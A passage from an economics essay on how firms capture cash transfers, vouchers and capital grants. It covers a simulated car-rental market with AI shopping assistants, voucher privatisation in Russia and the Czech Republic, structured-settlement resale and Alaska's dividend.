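Half the renters then get an assistant. In the main version, the assistant can cancel the add-on itself once the renter approves its plan. The researchers ran each market with and without assistants, and with companies that could change their terms and companies that could not.

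According to economic theory, assistants could raise prices for renters who don't have one. Suppose a company has 100 customers who each pay a $10 fee. If assistants help 50 of them avoid it, the company loses $500 and has to add $5 to everyone's daily rate to break even. The customers with assistants save $5 each, while the others still pay the fee plus an extra $5. Unaware hotel guests subsidised aware ones in the same way.

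The companies raised their daily rates by $4.40 on average and recovered a little over half of the fee revenue they had lost. Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day when companies could not respond, and $8.70 when they could. About $5 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from finding a car instead of relying on taxis. Before they had an assistant, 15% of these renters had ended up without a car and had to pay $120 for taxis.

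People without an assistant were not clearly worse off. Their spending rose by $0.38 a day, plus or minus $0.94, while a simpler model based on the same measurements had predicted a rise of $3.60. The companies charged higher rates but also cut their fees, and those cuts applied to everyone. This finding is less certain than the one about savings. In the first ten simulated markets, people without assistants paid $1.71 more, which was just statistically significant, but the effect disappeared when the researchers added another twenty markets.

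Whether the people left behind paid more depended mostly on how the companies set their fees and daily rates. The arrival of assistants cost them almost $4 a day in the simpler model, and almost $6 in another version, where renters did not read the terms. In both, they had been paying $13 to $15 a day in fees. Their fees had been about $13 in the main version too, but companies there raised daily rates by less than half as much as in the simpler model. In three versions where their fees had been only $2 to $6, they seemed to save money, though only one of the three results was statistically clear.

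Huang and Xiao also tested letting companies hand their fee-setting to a pricing tool. The tool recommends the fees that would earn a company the most, based on which of its customers have paid its fees. In six markets, the companies expected the tool to set their fees and had already stopped charging most of those fees. The table gives averages over the whole run.

| | Companies set the fees | Pricing tool sets the fees |
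|---|---|---|
| How often a company charged no fees once assistants arrived | 19% | 89% |
| Daily spending of renters with an assistant | $90.90 | $94.70 |
| Daily spending of the same renters without one | $101.30 | $99.80 |
| Change for people who never had one | $0.70 less | $3.00 less |

Assistants were worth about half as much when the tool set the fees, because there were few fees left to avoid. People with an assistant paid more than before, since other customers' fees no longer subsidised them. The change for people who never had an assistant was within the margin of error.

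This tool used only the company's own records, so its results don't show that companies should let software set their prices. The rent-setting tools that California and New Jersey have restricted can draw on competitors' data, which may help landlords keep prices high together.

A company can also keep collecting a fee by making it hard to cancel. Under normal conditions, assistants got the add-on cancelled in time for 97% of rentals, compared with 36% for renters on their own. When the company accepted cancellations only by phone, the assistants succeeded for only 13%. Real assistants may soon be able to make the call, but companies could then find other obstacles. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shops on Amazon for its users. An assistant is therefore much more useful if the law guarantees it access and makes cancelling easy. A US rule would have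 required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 over a procedural mistake.

A simulation like this can show that a chain of events is possible and which assumptions it depends on, but not how large the effects would be among real people. The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, while at most 1% of real online shoppers open a software licence before buying. The renters also sometimes went a whole day without booking a car, which made the assistants look more valuable. Huang and Xiao describe the results as applying only to a population that reads a lot and acts too little, because the renters exceeded a limit on reading that had been set in advance.

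The simulation also assumed that every assistant was loyal to its user. In September 2026, Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, which asks users before each purchase. But Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and the simulation did not test an assistant whose maker also earns money from the car-rental company.

### The safeguards compared

The last three safeguards in the table come from the programmes described earlier.

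| Safeguard | Channel | Evidence so far | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on seizing or signing over benefits | Steering | Courts enforce it, but nobody has measured the savings | Collect from the bank account after payday |
| Cap on loan rates | Price capture and steering | Fewer expensive loans; mixed effects on borrowers | Change the type of loan, or lend through an out-of-state bank |
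| Limits on credit-card fees | Steering | Saved US borrowers about $11.9 billion a year | Invent a fee the law doesn't cover |
| Same price for people on benefits | Price capture | No measured effect in Australia | Raise everyone's price, or alter the product |
| EU ban on exploitative AI | Steering | Very little enforcement | Keep each person's loss small |
| Bans on personalised prices | Price capture | Too new to judge | Raise the list price and choose who gets a discount |
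| Bans on shared rent algorithms | Price capture | Too new to judge; won't fix a housing shortage | Use software that relies on a landlord's own data |
| Full price shown from the start | Steering | Strong, from a large experiment | Move charges into extras that look optional |
| Duty of loyalty for advisers | Steering | Promising for human advisers, untested for AI | Call the adviser a sales tool |
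| Shopping assistants | Price capture and steering | Good in one experiment; market-wide effects only simulated | Block the assistant, or pay its maker |
| Outcome tests for colleges | Price capture and steering | Colleges manipulated earlier tests; the earnings test is new | Choose students who already earn well |
| Limits on what benefits can buy | Steering | Soda purchases fell by 13% over three months | Lobby over the list of products |
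| Betting bans | Steering | Brazil blocked 3 million people; effect on losses unknown | Unlicensed sites and relatives' accounts |

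## Does the form of the transfer change how much firms can take?

A firm that wants part of a cash payment has to persuade the person who receives it. If the state provides a service instead, the firm has to persuade the officials who award the contract. If the state gives people shares in companies, a buyer may have to persuade someone only once to get decades of their income.

### Who controls the capital

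*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts proposals for a post-labor economy by how much control they give citizens over the machines and companies that produce most income. Relying on rich people's charity gives citizens none. A UBI gives them a little, because they can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. With a public fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends even from companies that move abroad. Universal basic capital, in which each person owns shares, gives citizens those votes and dividends directly. The proposal that gives citizens the most control is deliberately extreme: each owner could switch off some of the machines, much as workers can strike.

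The case for plain cash is that people know what they need. Anyone who doubts that the UBI will last can use it to buy shares or a farm, and everyone else can spend it on something they want more. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might still hand out capital:

- People may save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they grew up in a world where they could always earn a wage.
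- If a few people own nearly everything, they may dominate politics. Wide ownership would then protect even those who would never have bought shares themselves.
- The state can do some things more cheaply in bulk, such as managing investments.

These are reasons to give people capital, but people might not keep it, and its managers might not serve them well. Trammell and Ho compare the choice to the one between cash and food stamps, which has a much longer record.

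### Cash and vouchers

Recipients can spread cash over many goods and buy less of whatever gets expensive, which limits how much firms in any one market can capture by raising prices. But any seller can take cash, including betting firms and lenders. A restricted voucher excludes those sellers and directs more money to approved ones, which may be able to raise their prices. It also gives firms a reason to lobby over which sellers are approved.

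Vouchers work worst when they pay whatever the seller charges, as rent vouchers and WIC do. The state could instead pay a fixed sum and let recipients keep what they save. If the sum is $1,100 and a tenant finds a flat for $950, she keeps $150, so she has a reason to leave a landlord who overcharges. An American housing experiment in the 1970s worked roughly like this and found no significant effect on market rents. The fixed payment may be one reason for that result, though many eligible families never joined.

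### Services

When the government provides a service for free, no firm sells it to the recipient, which removes most opportunities for steering. Free provision can also add supply, as the Mexican food parcels did. A government that buys for millions of people can also bargain for lower prices. RAND researchers found that US drug prices in 2022 were nearly 2.8 times those in 33 other countries, many of which negotiate prices nationally.

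Contractors can still capture the budget. In England, local councils pay for children's homes, and private companies run most of them. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, reported in 2022 that the largest providers made average operating profits of 22.6% of revenue from 2016 to 2020. Over the same period, their average weekly price per child rose from £2,977 to £3,830. Places were scarce and councils often needed one urgently, so they had little power to refuse high prices. The regulator advised against capping prices because it feared providers would close homes.

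Contractors can also gain by cutting quality. The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that private contractors have too strong an incentive to cut quality when the contract can't specify it in detail. A person with cash can leave a bad provider, but a child in a bad home usually can't. Public employees have less to gain from cutting quality, but they also have less reason to keep costs down.

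### Shares that people sold for a few dollars

Russia tried something close to a universal capital grant in 1992. Anyone could collect a voucher for 25 roubles, about five US cents, and later sell it or exchange it for shares in state companies. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) report that buyers paid less than $10 for a voucher in the first half of 1993. At those prices, the auctions valued all of Russian industry at about $5 billion, roughly as much as one large American company.

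*Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, published in The Moscow Times near the end of the programme in 1994, cites a poll in which 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing with them, and 46% had invested them. Inflation was eroding people's savings, and The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* describes street kiosks that offered cash for vouchers on the spot.

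We can't calculate how much of the vouchers' value the buyers captured, because nobody knew what the companies were worth. Boycko and colleagues thought outdated factories explained only part of the low prices. Managers and workers controlled most firms, so outsiders also had to worry that their shares would never pay them anything.

Boycko and colleagues, who had advised the government on the programme, defended letting people sell their vouchers because investors could then collect thousands of them and buy a stake large enough to challenge a company's managers. Seven investors bought 28% of the truck maker ZIL this way. But sales also concentrate the ownership that a capital grant is meant to spread. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to transfer their holdings, because otherwise the grant would stop reducing inequality.

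The Czech programme had a limit of this kind. Citizens paid about $34 for 1,000 points, which they could bid for shares but not redeem for cash, according to Fitzsimmons (2002) in *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance*. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* recounts that fewer than a million people had signed up before investment funds began advertising guaranteed buy-back prices. Registrations then surged, and more than six million people eventually took part. The funds collected 72% of the points in the first round.

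This protected people from selling too cheaply but left them dependent on the funds' managers. Ellerman explains in *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds* why those managers had little reason to improve the companies. Suppose a fund owns 30% of a company and pays its manager an annual fee of 3% of the fund's assets. If the manager makes the company worth $100 more, his fee rises by 90 cents. He can earn far more by having the company sign a contract with a firm he owns.

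*Investment funds in mass privatization* (1997), a World Bank note, found that both Russian and Czech funds had paid extremely low dividends. RFE/RL reports that Viktor Kožený, who founded the best-known Czech fund, made hundreds of millions of dollars at the expense of 800,000 small investors. Fitzsimmons concludes that bank-run funds had a positive influence on the companies they owned, but that did not guarantee small investors a share of the gains.

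### Injury payments sold at a discount

Americans who win compensation for a serious injury often receive it through a structured settlement, which pays them monthly over many years. These payments aren't government transfers, but Congress has given them a tax break since 1982 because it feared that victims would spend a lump sum and end up on public benefits. The contracts almost always forbid recipients to sell their payments.

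Companies buy structured settlement payments despite the ban on transferring them. Gordon (2020), in *Enforcing and Reforming Structured Settlement Protection Acts*, explains that buyers at first had the payments redirected to an address the buyers chose, and later paid insurers to waive the ban. By 2015, according to an industry estimate, 84,000 people had given up $13 billion in future payments for $5 billion in cash.

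Meitrodt and Norfleet of the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* analysed more than 2,400 deals in seven states and found that buyers kept about 60% of the money on average. That figure overstates capture, because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. For example, payments of $25,000 in three years, $30,000 in five and $50,000 in ten add up to $105,000, but at an interest rate of 5% they are worth about $76,000 now. A buyer who pays 40% of the total, or $42,000, keeps 60% of the payments but only about 45% of their present value. Part of that 45% covers advertising and legal costs.

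Some deals were much worse. Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody in 2015 led to protests in Baltimore, had suffered lead poisoning as a child. He and his siblings sold $435,000 of future payments, worth about $280,000 at the time, for $54,000. A Minnesota man with brain damage sold more than $500,000 of payments for $12,001, according to the Star Tribune's *Gov. Tim Walz signs law addressing settlement abuses*.

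Buyers also return to people who have already sold, and in more than two-thirds of the cases reviewed for the Star Tribune's *Relentless tactics target wary sellers*, people accepted worse terms in later sales than in their first. Prices may have improved since some of these deals. Gordon cites one company's estimate that the sales it saw in 2020 were equivalent to borrowing at 7% to 8% a year.

### What resale limits did

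Since 2002 a 40% federal tax has applied to these purchases unless a state court finds that the sale is in the seller's best interest. Gordon cites industry estimates that judges approve at least 95% of proposed sales. The buyer and the seller both want the deal, so usually nobody argues against it. Minnesota also required sellers to consult an independent financial adviser, but Meitrodt (2021) found that many advisers had illegal ties to the buyers and that the consultations rarely changed anything.

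Judges rejected many more sales when they appointed a guardian to investigate. *Guardians Change Tide* (Norfleet and Meitrodt, 2021) reports that judges in Albuquerque appointed one in nearly half of cases and approved only 42% of those sales, compared with nine in ten in Minnesota. This comparison overstates the guardians' effect because judges usually appointed them for sellers who had children or cognitive problems.

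Maryland allowed judges to appoint guardians from 2016 and made buyers register with the state. Buyers filed an estimated 500 to 1,000 requests a year before the change and about 50 in 2019. Some buyers may have moved elsewhere. NSSTA's *Protecting Structured Settlements From Factoring Industry Abuses* reports that business shifted to South Carolina when neighbouring states tightened their rules. NSSTA represents companies that set up structured settlements, so it has an interest in discouraging resale.

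Advice can also raise the price sellers get. In Washington, D.C., judges send sellers to free lawyers who know what other sellers were paid. Only about a tenth of the clients cancel the sale, but most keep at least 50% of their money, up from about 35%.

Under a 2022 change to Minnesota law, judges must appoint a lawyer to investigate when the seller appears to have a mental or cognitive impairment, and the buyer pays up to $2,000 of the cost (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Handbook for Attorney Advisers Appointed Under Minn. Stat. § 549.405*, 2025).

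This would be hard to do for a whole population. The Washington lawyers typically spend about ten hours on each client. If 1% of 260 million American adults tried to sell their shares in a year, the same help would take 26 million hours of lawyers' time. A universal capital grant would therefore probably need either a flat ban on sales or one standard procedure for everyone.

### Dividends from a public fund

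People can't sell shares that belong to a public fund. Such a fund can also be cheap to run. Norway's oil fund costs less than 0.05% of its assets a year to manage, or under $50 on $100,000, while a private manager who charged 2% would take $2,000. Norway uses its fund to pay for public services. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, which sellers can compete for like any other cash.

Alaska's dividend is most vulnerable in the legislature. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for it after oil revenue collapsed, cutting it to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The state could have raised taxes instead, so businesses and rich residents had an incentive to use political capture to get a smaller dividend, although this doesn't show that they caused the cut.

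### A payment date that every shop knows

Most Alaskans get their Permanent Fund Dividend (PFD) in October, and car dealers, furniture shops and airlines advertise "PFD sales" around then. These promotions suggest that a known payment date can make sellers compete. Jones and Marinescu found no significant effect on prices, which is consistent with this, but their yearly data could hide a brief rise in October. Nobody seems to have checked whether the advertised discounts are real.

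Researchers disagree about whether people spend more when the dividend arrives. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003) used a government survey and found no noticeable increase, as we would expect if households had planned for the payment. Lorenz Kueng (2018) used records from a personal finance app and found that spending on services and everyday goods rose by about 25 cents per dollar of dividend within three months. The increase was largest among people with high incomes, who could most easily afford to time their spending badly. So the extra spending is weak evidence that sellers exploit people who are short of money.

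A large payment on one day can do harm in other ways. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020) found that police in Anchorage recorded 14% more substance-abuse incidents the day after the dividend arrived. Smaller, more frequent payments would leave people less to spend at once and shorten the wait for those who run out of money. Brian Baugh and Jialan Wang found that Social Security recipients had more overdrafts and payday loans when they waited five weeks for a payment instead of four.

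Paying different people on different days makes a single mass promotion less useful. The gain is probably small, since US grocers don't raise prices when SNAP benefits arrive and advertise soda only slightly more. Staggered dates also won't stop a company that knows each customer's payment date from making an offer that day. Limits on the use of payment data would do more to prevent that.

### Indexing, payment systems and housing supply

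Indexing a payment to prices protects recipients when firms charge more, but the state pays the difference. Suppose a household receives $2,000 a month and spends $600 on rent. If all rents rise by 10%, the household's cost of living goes up by $60, or 3% of the payment, and an indexed payment rises by the same $60. The landlord still gains $60, but it comes from taxpayers instead of the tenant. A national index gives a single landlord no reason to raise the rent, because the rent on one flat hardly affects the index. A local rent index would be riskier in a town where a few landlords own most of the homes, because their rents would largely determine it.

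Indexing a UBI to capital income would let recipients benefit from economic growth. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against indexing so that the UBI grows more slowly than their profits. Giving people shares instead would avoid this dispute because dividends rise automatically with profits.

The company that delivers the payment should not also sell things to recipients, the way Net1 did in South Africa. Separating delivery from sales doesn't protect people from every seller, though. Brazil's central bank runs the payment system Pix, and betting firms still received billions of reais through it.

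Housing supply probably matters more than any of these details, because landlords are the sellers most likely to take a large share. Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land in 2016, and construction boomed. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy, an economist at the University of Auckland, estimates that six years later, rents for family-sized homes were more than a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been. He compared Auckland with a weighted mix of other New Zealand towns, which may have differed in ways he could not measure. Because new housing takes time to lower rents, a government that expects to pay a UBI in 2035 would need to change its planning rules several years earlier.

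### Which form suits which market

| Form | Capture it limits | Capture it invites | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Price capture in any one market | Steering by lenders, betting firms and others | Goods with many competing sellers, such as clothes |
| Restricted voucher | Steering towards anything off the list | Higher prices for listed goods; lobbying over the list | Goods that sellers can easily supply more of, such as basic food |
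| Public service | Steering of recipients | Overcharging, poor quality and lobbying by contractors | Things people can't judge or shop around for, such as emergency care |
| Shares for each person | Political capture through cuts to a yearly payment | Cheap buyouts; high fees and self-dealing by managers | Long-term income, if people can't sell and fees are low |
| Public fund dividend | Cheap buyouts and high fees | Steering, as with cash; lobbying to cut the dividend | Long-term income where government is honest and stable |

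None of these forms works well for housing where builders can't add homes. Cash and vouchers raise rents there, and dividends do too if they add to people's income. Public housing helps only if it adds to the total number of homes.

Part of the disagreement is about values. In 2019 a 27-year-old woman in Albuquerque asked a judge to let her sell a payment of $89,143, due in 32 months, for $70,000. She was close to defaulting on her student loans and couldn't afford nappies for her daughter. Her guardian advised against the sale, and she later withdrew the request. The offer was equivalent to borrowing at about 9.5% a year, which is less than most credit cards charge. A ban on such sales would have saved Freddie Gray's family a lot of money, but it would also stop people like her from using their own money when they need it.

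Gordon suggests that states could run auctions in which companies bid for the payments. Auctions would help people who have decided to sell get a fair price, but they would not satisfy anyone who thinks the state should protect a person's future income even from her own informed choice.
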